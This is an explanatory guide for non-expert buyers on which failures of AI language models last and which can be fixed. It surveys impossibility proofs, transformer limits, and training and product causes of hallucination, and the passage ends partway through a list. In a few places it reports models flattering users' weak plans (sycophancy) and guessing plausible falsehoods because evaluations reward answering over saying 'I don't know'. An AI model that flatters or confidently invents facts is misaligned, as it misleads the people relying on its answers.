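# Which failures of AI language models will last and which can be fixed: a guide for buyers and other non-expert decision makers

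## Where can a failure come from, and what evidence shows its source?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. These products are capable but uneven. A chatbot may draft a sound contract clause and then cite a court case that never existed. This is a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. A chatbot may also praise a poor business plan because the user seems fond of it, which researchers call sycophancy. Vendors regularly announce that they have fixed such faults, while critics regularly claim that nobody ever will.

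Someone who has to sign a contract or approve a deployment cannot inspect the model to find out who is right about whether a failure can be fixed. Much of the answer depends on where the failure comes from. A fault that the vendor could remove by changing a setting calls for a different contract from one that no computer program could avoid.

### From raw text to chatbot

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text that it handles as single units. A token is often part of a word, and a long word may be split into three or four. To produce an answer, the model takes in all the text so far, computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, and adds one of them to the text. It repeats this hundreds of times for a single reply.

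Nearly all current models are transformers, a network design that passes text through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. A hard question gets no more layers per token than an easy one, so a transformer can do more work on a problem only by writing more tokens.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections between the network's units, rather than on instructions a programmer wrote for each question. Training adjusts those weights when the network makes mistakes. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text from a very large collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds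 of millions of US dollars. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with a list of similar questions, since web pages often do.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on worked examples, on ratings from people or other models, and on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. This stage needs less computing than pretraining but a great deal of human labour. Much recent progress has come from post-training that produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The Safety Report compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and gave a justification for each line. A reasoning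 model worked through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering "coffee".

Customers buy a model plus a product layer, which is everything the vendor puts around the model, including standing instructions, search, calculators, memory, filters and the interface. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Vendors can change the product layer, and retrain the model lightly, without repeating pretraining, so a product can behave differently from one month to the next.

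### Five sources, and who can do something about each

| Source | What it means | Plain example | Who can change it, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical limit | No computer program of any design can avoid the failure entirely | Stating, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever | Nobody. A buyer can only narrow the task so that the impossible cases stay out of it |
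| Statistical limit | The training data do not settle the answer | The birthday of a private person whom the training text never mentions | Whoever can supply the missing record: the vendor through search, the customer by attaching a document. Failing that, the model can abstain, that is, decline to answer |
| Architectural limit | The failure follows from the design of the network | Following a parcel through several hundred swaps and naming the final holder at once, with no working | The developer, with a new design and a new pretraining run. Written-out steps or an outside tool may get round the limit for very little |
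| Training choice | The developer could remove the cause by training the same network differently | Praise for a weak business plan, because raters gave high marks to praise | The developer, usually with another round of post-training |
| Product choice | The vendor could remove the cause without retraining | A chatbot that misses last week's news because the vendor left web search off | The vendor, or the customer where the settings allow it, often within days |

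The costs in the last column are typical, but actual costs vary widely. Reversing a pretraining choice, such as leaving out most text in a certain language, may cost as much as a new architecture. Post-training can cost much less. The Safety Report describes researchers who post-trained highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples that a stronger model had generated.

Many failures also have several sources at once. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, identifies three sources of the biases that models share with people, such as putting too much weight on whatever came first in a list. Models are pretrained on text in which people make the same errors, the transformer lets each token draw only on earlier ones, and human raters reward answers that match their own biases. Hiring better raters would therefore remove only part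 of the problem.

### How long is "lasting"?

A failure is durable if it is likely to remain, at a rate that matters, in the products on sale during the period a decision covers. Buyers rarely need to know whether it will last forever. A developer might be able to fix a failure in its next round of post-training but not release the result for nine months. That failure is durable for a six-month pilot, but perhaps not for a four-year contract. The rate that matters depends on how the product is used. One invented detail in a thousand answers is a nuisance in draft marketing copy but a serious problem in drug dosing.

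Durability also depends on two things that the source of a failure does not settle.

A product can hide a limit of the model inside it. For example, a model may be bad at multiplying long numbers while the product multiplies them perfectly, because it sends the problem to a calculator. The limit can reappear when a company builds its own service on a vendor's model through a programming interface instead of buying the finished chatbot, since the company may get the model without the calculator. A demonstration on the vendor's website is then weak evidence about what the company will receive.

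A fault that a developer could fix may also last for years because nobody profits from fixing it. Flattery is a likely example, since many users enjoy it. The Safety Report notes that models also perform worse in languages with little text online. More text and more raters would presumably help, but whether a developer pays for them depends on how many customers speak the language. Research follows a similar pattern. Once products could use calculators, the incentive to improve the models' own arithmetic was mostly gone, and Song and colleagues observe that reliance on outside tools increasingly overshadows that work.

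### What each kind of evidence can show

Only a proof can establish a logical limit. A proof applies to future models as well as present ones, but only under its own assumptions, and it seldom shows how often a failure will happen. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents hallucination and four other failures as limits that persist however large models grow. A buyer would still have to find out whether a model gives one wrong answer in five or one in a million.

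Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows when a failure arose. If the fault appears only after post-training, post-training introduced it and the developer can in principle train it away. Researchers have used this comparison to study sycophancy. If the base model already has the fault, the source is harder to identify, because the fault could come from the data or the design. Base models also do not respond to questions as an assistant would, so a low score may only mean that the test did not suit them. The leading commercial developers seldom publish their base models, so outsiders have to run the comparison on openly released ones.

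Buyers can run one kind of test on their own by keeping the model the same and changing only the prompt, the tools or the time allowed for reasoning. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports an example using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With 15 disks, the shortest solution takes 32,767 moves, and models did badly when they had to list them one by one. When researchers asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several 2025 models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. So the models could produce the method but failed to carry it out move by move. If a new prompt or more reasoning time removes a failure, the trained model already had what the task needed. If only a tool removes it, the model still has the fault, but the product can work around it. If nothing helps, the test reveals very little about the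 cause, which could be the training or the design. Success with one wording is also weak evidence, because Song and colleagues collect many cases in which reordering the options of a multiple-choice question, or renaming a variable in a piece of code, changes the result.

If one company's transformer fails at a task and another company's succeeds, the architecture cannot be the whole explanation. If they all fail, the cause may be the architecture or something else the companies share, such as similar training recipes and much of the same web text. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) shows how easily reasoning from a shared failure can go wrong. Marín tested two openly published families of transformers, OPT and Pythia, on mathematics questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Accuracy stayed at 19–20% while the OPT models grew 240-fold, below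 the 25% expected from blind guessing. Because accuracy was also flat in the independently trained Pythia family, Marín took this to suggest an architectural limit, but left the question open in the conclusion.

Leaving the question open was right. The experiments dated from January 2024 and used models that were already old. By early 2026, according to the Safety Report, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU as a whole, and most leading models are also transformers. In a later experiment in the same paper, two of the same OPT models start from 50% and 44% on MMLU, and the paper does not explain why these scores differ from those in its main result. The below-chance scores in the main result suggest that something other than a lack of mathematical ability contributed to them, perhaps a habit of favouring certain answer letters.

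The trend over successive releases shows whether a weakness is shrinking in practice, which often decides a purchase. It does not identify the cause, because vendors change the data, the training and the software around the model together. It can also make a model look better than it is if the training data included the test questions.

Controlled training experiments leave the least room for other explanations of a failure. Researchers train small networks from scratch on data they generate themselves and change one factor at a time, so they know what caused any change in the result. However, a network a thousandth the size of a commercial model, trained only on number puzzles, may not behave like a chatbot.

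### Data or design: a dispute over similar mistakes

Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, has made the most systematic use of this last method. *Physics of Language Models*, part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025), uses five artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. In the task for reasoning depth, the text lists in scrambled order which item points to which, and the network has to name the item that is, for example, eight links from a given start. The other tasks are tracing many dependencies at once, storing facts from made-up biographies, doing nested arithmetic from memorised tables, and learning an invented grammar. Allen-Zhu trained transformers and three rival designs, each at several sizes, on identical data in the same order and for the same number of steps. The networks had to reason without writing out intermediate steps.

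Allen-Zhu argues that failures in complex reasoning "typically stem from deficiencies in training data, not architectural limitations". Ordinary text contains few hard problems, and too few of medium difficulty for a network to progress from easy ones to hard ones. Allen-Zhu similarly attributes mistakes in long arithmetic to limited exposure to such sums. For example, Llama 3 70B, an openly released model from Meta, gets 452,352 + 547,647 wrong.

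The introduction gives that view as a reason for designing the experiments in a certain way, but the experiments do not test it directly, because they hold the data constant and vary the network design. Comparing two parts of the study does give it some support. A small transformer trained on the artificial data, which was graded in difficulty, could follow four links, while networks roughly ten times larger, trained on 100 billion tokens of real text, could not follow two. These larger networks were given three people's birth years and told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. Every design scored 30–36% on the others' birth years, about what guessing would give. The two tasks are different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

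In the main experiment, Allen-Zhu changed the network's design by adding a small component, the Canon layer, which mixes the network's internal record of each token with its records of the three tokens before. The change made a small transformer less than half a percent larger and let it follow chains two to four times as long. In one version of the task, the standard transformer scored near zero at four links, while the modified one exceeded 50% at eight. Allen-Zhu interprets this as a gain in efficiency rather than evidence of an architectural limit. With unlimited data and training steps, the standard transformer could eventually reach comparable accuracy, so its failure after a fixed amount of training shows slow learning, not inability. That is a fair reading, but if a skill takes an impractical amount of training to learn, the product a buyer gets will still lack it.

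Zhang looks at similar mistakes and reaches the opposite verdict. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, two well-known models, GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, gave the wrong answer, yet both could explain correctly how to compare decimals. Zhang calls this "not a limitation of scale, training data, or prompting techniques" and offers three reasons:

- A model's internal representation of a token averages over every context in which the token occurs. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal".
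- The parts of a transformer that would have to do the arithmetic end up storing patterns from past examples instead of a general method.
- Predicting the next token gives a model no reason to connect its description of a procedure with its performance of it. In Llama 2 7B, explanations of arithmetic and worked sums formed clearly separate clusters among the model's internal representations.

Most of these observations come from one small and now dated model. Zhang also cites a proof that transformers with a fixed number of layers, answering in a single pass, can solve only problems in a class known as TC0, but wrongly states that multiplication lies outside that class. Multiplying two whole numbers is a textbook example of a TC0 problem, so the proof gives no reason to think that a transformer cannot multiply.

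Allen-Zhu and Zhang flatly disagree about similar errors, mostly because they define "architecture" differently. Allen-Zhu means the network alone, while Zhang also includes the standard way of training it. Zhang explicitly attributes the failure of the arithmetic parts to what training teaches them to do, and grants that in principle they could approximate multiplication. Zhang also accepts that networks trained only on arithmetic can avoid the trouble with number representations. Under the definitions used here, a cause that disappears when the same network is trained differently is a training choice, so a good part of Zhang's evidence belongs in the training row of the table.

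Allen-Zhu studies what a model design could learn from ideal data, while Zhang studies what existing models did learn from the internet. Neither tests a finished product with its tools and reasoning steps switched on. Zhang deliberately excludes both, and treats calculators, code and written-out steps as ways to work around a defect that remains.

Multiplication provides a direct test. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. After standard training on questions and answers alone, it got about 1% of products right. It learned the digits at either end but did not learn the middle ones, each of which depends on many pairs of digits at once. The researchers then trained the same design on examples that included the intermediate steps, removing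 a few at a time until only question and answer remained, and accuracy reached 100%. They trained a third version without the steps but added a training signal that rewarded it for keeping track of the running sum, and accuracy reached 99%.

So the network's design could support the skill, but the standard training didn't produce it. When Bai and colleagues enlarged the network to twelve layers and kept the standard training, it still scored about 1%. A model's failure to improve with size therefore doesn't prove an architectural limit, though people often cite it as proof. The experiment covered only four-digit numbers and a network that does nothing but multiply, and the extra training signal was designed specifically for multiplication, so the result doesn't show that a developer could cheaply give a general chatbot the same skill.

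The way a problem is presented to a model can also create a difficulty that the problem itself does not have. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication looks hard only because researchers feed the digits to the network as a single line of text. When the digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring digits, and a network with 321 adjustable numbers is enough. That network is not a transformer, so the finding does not rule out the transformer's design as a cause of the failure.

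### What "fundamental" means in the research

Much of the literature calls a failure "fundamental" without specifying whether it comes from data or design, and a buyer could easily take the word to mean permanent. In their survey, Song and colleagues divide failures into fundamental failures, limitations specific to a field of application, and robustness problems, where small changes in wording produce different answers. They first describe fundamental failures as "usually intrinsic to LLM architectures" (the designs of large language models), but their closing discussion uses a much broader definition that also includes failures caused by training constraints.

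The survey's use of the label fits the wider sense. It applies the label to the human-like biases, which come partly from data and raters, and to counting failures, for which it lists the make-up of the training data among the causes. It also includes the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". The survey links this failure to the way today's chatbots learn to predict text in one direction. The reversal curse does not affect BERT, an older transformer that learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap.

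In this usage, "fundamental" mainly means that a failure occurs across many tasks, so it is likely to occur in a buyer's application too. But a buyer can't tell from the word who could remove the failure, or whether anyone will do so before the contract ends.

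## What do the proofs that AI must fail establish?

A proof that a failure is unavoidable carries more weight than a claim that it is "fundamental", because no amount of engineering can overturn a proof. The proof that managers meet most often is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which shows that every language model, however large and well trained, will give false answers to some questions. The mathematics is sound, but it matters much less for products than the title suggests.

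### An answer key that contradicts every model

Xu and colleagues replace the real world with a formal one in which every question has exactly one correct answer, listed in an answer key. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it contradicts the key on at least one question. They then construct a key that no model on a given list can match. They use diagonalisation, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

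1. List the models. The list may be endless, provided that a program could write it out. One such list holds every program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input ("polynomial time"), and Xu and colleagues place all existing language models on it. Each stage of a model's training gets its own entry.
2. List the questions. Every question is a finite string of characters, so a program can number them all.
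3. Draw a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and fill in the answers.
4. Go down the diagonal, taking the first model's answer to question 1, the second model's answer to question 2, and so on. Each time, write a different answer into the key.

With three models and yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
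| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Answer key | no | no | yes |

Model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on for every model. In a variant of this construction, each model makes infinitely many errors. The answer key for question 100, for example, is an answer that none of the first 100 models gives, which is always possible when answers are free text. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

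The argument covers every design because it uses only the answer a model gives to each question. A larger model, a committee of models or a model that checks its own work is another row in the table. The result is slightly weaker for the set of all computable models, because no program can list every model that always produces an answer. For each of those models there is a key it fails to match, but the key may differ from model to model.

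The proof gives no error rate, though. Whoever builds the answer key looks at the models' answers first and then chooses the truth to contradict them. Real facts, such as the date a supplier filed its accounts, do not depend on what a chatbot will answer. The proof also does not account for how often people ask each question, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work offers little insight into probabilities.

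They also do not cover two kinds of product. A model that declines a question does not hallucinate on it, and the theorem does not apply to a model that gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a database or a calculator. Many business products have such tools. Xu and colleagues present as a direct corollary the claim that models without outside aids or human control cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically. The advice may well be wise, but the theorem does not support it, because a theorem without an error rate cannot rule out a model that errs less often than the person it replaces.

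Some of the problem inputs in these proofs are more concrete, such as a request to list every string of *n* letters that uses only *a* and *b*. That list has 2ⁿ entries, more than a million at 20 letters, so no model limited to polynomial time can finish it for long strings.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* repeats the diagonal argument and adds a case in which the correct answers were not constructed to contradict the models. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a model always answered yes or no and was wrong about only 50 programs. A program that checked a list of those 50 corrections before consulting the model would be right in every case, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument rules out any finite number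 of errors, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

This is a logical limit in the strict sense. The paper treats it as practically relevant because users ask whether a loop in their code will end. But the theorem concerns a model that must decide, for every possible program, whether it will end, and a programmer can tell whether many individual loops will end by reading them.

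The paper also calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional" because each model makes infinitely many errors. (The formula in its proof proves only one error per model, but the variant by Xu and colleagues does prove infinitely many.) But the number of errors that exist doesn't determine how often users will meet one.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

If half of the questions people asked were one word long, a quarter two words, an eighth three, and so on, only about one in a million would be longer than 20 words. There are infinitely many possible questions longer than that, so a model could fail on all of them and hardly anyone would notice.

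Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this observation in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They assume that the training examples have correct answers and come from the same mix of questions that users will ask. Given enough such examples, a suitable training procedure can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired, whatever the correct answers are. The diagonal theorem still holds, but Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the data or the training method explains it, not the diagonal argument.

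A vendor could easily misuse this result as a promise. The training procedure in the proof is a "rote memoriser", which stores the answers to short questions it has seen and returns a blank for everything else. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With just 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without assumptions about language, no method could do much better in the worst case, and they offer the memoriser purely as a rebuttal. Their theorem removes one argument that hallucination is permanent, but it doesn't establish what it would take to reduce it.

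The assumption that future questions will resemble the training examples has also been disputed. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (October 2025), Bowen Xu, who was not part of the Singapore group, argues that it fails for any system that has to deal with new tasks and a changing world. He separates false memorisation, where a model contradicts something in its training data, from false generalisation, where it wrongly extends past experience to a new case. Developers can in principle correct false memorisation, since the training data are finite. False generalisation is inevitable, he argues, because past experience can't guarantee what will happen next. He gives the example of Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed every morning and so expects to be fed on the morning it is slaughtered.

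Adding a second model to catch the errors doesn't solve the problem, because the second model has to generalise too. Declining every unfamiliar question would make the system useless. For example, a system that has been told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to double 1.

Bowen Xu rejects the diagonal argument. He points out that real questions have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them and the "infinitely many errors" cannot occur. His own argument is closer to philosophy than to a theorem about networks, and he accepts that it also applies to people. Companies still employ accountants, who also sometimes generalise wrongly. For a buyer, the useful point is that an error rate measured on last year's customer questions is evidence about questions of that kind, and may not hold after the company launches a new product.

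### How much can a model answer without error?

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. Imamura (2026) therefore asks, in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong if it may decline the rest.

The answer comes from an older result in logic. The usual axioms of arithmetic prove some statements, refute others, and leave the rest unsettled. No program that always finishes can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it is allowed to decline the unsettled ones. Logicians therefore call the provable and refutable statements "computably inseparable". So a system that is never wrong must decline some questions that the axioms do settle.

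A program could instead search through all possible proofs until it found one that proved or disproved the statement. If such a proof existed, the program would eventually answer correctly. Otherwise it would search forever, and the user would never know whether to keep waiting.

Imamura does not estimate how often real systems err or how many ordinary questions they would have to decline. The limit also depends on the subject. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a procedure exists that answers every question correctly, though a particular language model may not follow it. Still, a buyer would do well to copy the change of question. Instead of asking "Does it hallucinate?", the buyer can ask what share of questions the product answers and what share of those answers are wrong. A vendor can improve either figure by making the other worse.

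### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The theorems above hold for programs of any design. Others concern the transformer specifically, and start from its fixed number of layers.

Researchers compare a transformer with a circuit, a diagram of simple gates that each turn yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. An AND gate outputs yes if all its inputs are yes, an OR gate if at least one is, and a threshold gate if at least a set number are. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through from input to output. A fixed-depth circuit can use more gates for longer inputs, but not more depth. It is like an office that can hire any number of clerks but must finish every case in five rounds of memos. Such an office handles work that splits into independent pieces very well but struggles when each step needs the result of the one before.

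Parity, the task of determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, exposes the weakness. As the string grows, a fixed-depth circuit of AND and OR gates needs exponentially many gates to compute parity. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, uses this 1986 result as an example of a limit that needs no unproved assumption. Michael Hahn (2020) proved a similar result, that a simplified transformer cannot compute parity on long strings. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on others, and in Hahn's simplified version each attention unit looks at a single position.

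Attention in real language models averages over many positions. David Chiang and Peter Cholak (2022) built a transformer with this kind of attention that computes parity perfectly. For averaging attention, Hahn showed only that, under certain conditions, the influence of any one bit on the output shrinks as the text gets longer, so the right answer becomes fragile.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed more generally that a fixed-depth circuit of threshold gates can imitate one pass through a transformer that stores its numbers with limited precision. The transformer therefore cannot do anything in one pass that those circuits cannot do. A likely example is tracking a parcel through an ever longer list of swaps among five people and naming the final holder straight away. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no fixed-depth threshold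 circuit of reasonable size can do this. According to *Every Layer Counts* (2026), it is still unknown whether letting their depth grow with the problem makes threshold circuits any more powerful. The claim about swaps also concerns ever longer lists, so nobody can use it to predict whether a particular model will fail at 20 swaps or at 2,000.

Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou prove in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that a single attention layer cannot always combine two lookups, as in finding a person's grandmother from a list of who is whose mother. If the family tree is large enough, the layer cannot pass along all the information the task requires, so it must get some trees wrong. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only one layer, and commercial models stack dozens. The paper's results for deeper transformers rely on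 conjectures.

Writing out the steps changes all of this, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. For the parcel, the model writes down who holds it after the first swap, then uses that line and the second swap to write the next one. Three hundred swaps take three hundred easy steps. For the grandmother, the model writes down the mother's name, then looks up that name.

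*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps. If the number of steps may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With only a handful of steps, it gains very little. Extra steps do not remove the limits established by the diagonal argument and the halting problem, which apply to every program.

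These theorems describe what a network could do with the right weights, but training may never find those weights, as happened with the multiplication networks of Bai and colleagues. For tasks with long chains of dependent steps, buyers should therefore test the exact mode they plan to use. A fast, cheap mode that allows little or no written reasoning may run into a limit that the vendor's slower mode avoids.

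### When the assumption under a proof turns out to be false

Many of these proofs show that no algorithm can do a certain task quickly if a particular conjecture is true. In October 2026, two of the most widely used conjectures turned out to be false.

Both concern satisfiability problems. In the best known, 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether any choice of values for *n* yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list, with at most three variables in each condition. Trying every choice can take 2ⁿ attempts. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed in 1999, the time needed must grow exponentially with *n*. Under its strong version, SETH, even a modest saving in the exponent becomes impossible as the conditions get longer. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both hypotheses within the same month.

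This has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a problem that large.

The best-known proof about language models to be undermined concerns the computation needed for long documents. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling a document's length quadruples the comparisons. Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture in complexity theory, is false. SETH is false, so the theorem as stated no longer limits anything.

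Most of the argument for the quadratic limit on attention can be saved, because it uses an intermediate problem called Orthogonal Vectors. Suppose a company has two lists of employees and wants to find a pair, one from each list, whose busy hours never overlap. The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture holds that, for large lists, no method is much faster than checking every pair. SETH implied this conjecture, which can be true even though SETH is false. Chukhin reports that the conjecture remains open and that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed up the search for such pairs. He also proved a version of it outright for fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates. The quadratic limit now depends on this conjecture, which has lost its main support.

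Attention compares tokens using short lists of numbers, and the limit depends on how long those lists are. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) presents a method whose computing time grows almost in proportion to the document's length when the lists have two or three entries. With four or five entries, the time grows as the length to the power 4/3. For lists of 128, a common size in large models, the paper's formula gives a power of about 1.97, so the method is barely faster than comparing every pair of tokens. The limit applies to computing attention accurately, but a developer can approximate it or choose a design that does not compare every pair, perhaps with some loss of quality. The limit therefore affects the price of processing long documents, but does not directly affect whether the answers are right.

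*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many bounds based on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture that assumes less and that the new algorithms do not contradict. Other limits never depended on ETH or SETH.

| Limit | What the proof assumes | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every model has an answer key that defeats it (Xu and colleagues) | Nothing unproved | Unchanged |
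| Polynomial-time models must fail on some satisfiability problems (Xu and colleagues) | P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are slow to solve although their solutions are quick to check | Unchanged, since P versus NP is still open |
| A transformer cannot follow ever longer lists of swaps in one pass | Fixed-depth threshold circuits cannot do it | Unchanged, and still unproved |
| Accurate attention takes quadratic time | SETH | Holds if the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is true |
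| Deciding whether three colours suffice for a network, with no two linked points alike, takes exponential time | ETH | Slightly weaker bound, if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true (Brunner and colleagues) |

### Four questions for any impossibility claim

A non-specialist can learn a lot about an impossibility claim by asking which system it is about, on which inputs the system fails, how often, and under which assumption. These questions apply to *LLMs will hallucinate forever*, an article from IMD, a Swiss business school. In it, Parra Moyano (2025) tells executives that hallucination is a "Gödelian inevitability", referring to a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, and says that an OpenAI paper on hallucination confirms that the problem is not just a bug.

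Gödel's theorem applies to consistent sets of axioms that a program can list and that are strong enough for arithmetic. In any such system, some true statements have no proof. Parra Moyano treats a model's training data as such a system. But web text is not a set of axioms, and he describes it as inconsistent, which alone rules out applying the theorem. The OpenAI paper makes a statistical argument that does not depend on Gödel.

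The inputs also differ. Gödel's unprovable truths are statements of arithmetic, while the article's examples are an invented financial figure, a regulatory case that does not exist and a physically impossible product. One can check the first against a ledger and the second against a public register, and an engineer can assess the third.

Gödel's theorem doesn't give an error rate. The article gives figures only for abstention (declining to answer), which it puts at about 1% in OpenAI's earlier models and over 50% in GPT-5. It doesn't describe the questions, and a model that often abstains may still make many errors. But the figures do show a large change from one generation of models to the next, which makes a claim about "forever" harder to defend.

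The argument also assumes that the model works only from its training data and has to answer. But many products can search the web or read a customer's documents. Parra Moyano writes that an AI lacks the human capacity to say "I do not know", but two paragraphs later he reports that GPT-5 does so more than half the time. His advice to have sceptical people review AI output may be good, but to decide how much review to pay for, a company would need to know how often the product it uses is wrong, and on which tasks.

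## Why do models invent facts, and how much of it can be removed?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the OpenAI paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues that Parra Moyano cited, traces hallucination to training data and scoring. Training text leaves many facts unsettled, and a model that has learned to continue text fluently fills the gaps with plausible falsehoods. Developers then compare models using tests on which a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score. Developers cannot train a model to recall a fact that its data lack, but they can train it to answer "I don't know".

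Both causes may be at work in the paper's first example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) argues that good prediction can produce false statements even when every sentence in the training data is true. One of its examples is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well. But if a program uses the same predictions to write whole sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them will be false, because the possible combinations of person, meal and restaurant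 vastly outnumber the lunches people actually ate.

Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, meaning that no rule lets anyone work them out. But a network can learn the rule for comparing numbers, so there is no statistical reason for it to wrongly answer questions like "Is 572 smaller than 120,523?"

How often a model invents arbitrary facts depends on how many of them its training text lacks. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, so the Good–Turing estimate uses the number of facts that appear exactly once. If you remove one statement from the training text, the rest will still contain the same fact unless it appeared only once. The share of statements whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same sources will contain a fact the training text lacks.

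Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 100 million times. In 80 million of those statements, the person's birthday also appears elsewhere in the text, as Einstein's does. The other 20 million, perhaps from obituaries, each give a birthday that appears only once. Because these make up 20% of the statements, about 20% of new birthday statements from the same sources will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. For those people it can only guess among 365 dates, so it will be right about once in 365 attempts. If the model names dates for unfamiliar people as often as its sources do, close to 20% of its birthday statements will be false.

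Kalai and colleagues calculate a guaranteed minimum error rate by subtracting three corrections from this figure. The first is about half a percentage point when there are 364 possible wrong dates. The second allows for chance and shrinks as the data grow, from nearly 12 points for one million statements to about 1.5 points for 100 million. With 100 million statements, the minimum in the example is about 18% before subtracting the third correction, which is for miscalibration.

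A model is calibrated in this sense if the probabilities it gives to pieces of text match how often such text occurs. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. This is different from whether a chatbot's statements about its own confidence are accurate. Standard pretraining pushes a network towards this kind of calibration, so the third correction should be small for a base model. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is almost exactly the share of one-off facts, so nobody could prove that all calibrated models must have a much higher error rate. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

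The argument predicts few errors about facts that the training text repeats, and models rarely get a country's capital wrong. It does not explain why models invent references to books and articles, because publishers and authors advertise their work and most titles appear many times. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network with a limited number of connections cannot store every title accurately alongside everything else, although a database built from the same text could.

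### Writing a true statement and recognising one

The 2025 paper extends the argument from one-off facts to errors of every kind, by comparing two tasks. One is to write a true statement, and the other is to judge whether a given statement is true. Any base model can serve as a judge:

1. Take true statements from the same sources as the training text, and mix them with an equal number of false ones picked at random.
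2. Accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and reject it otherwise. The cut-off is one divided by the number of possible false statements.
3. Count how often the judge is wrong.

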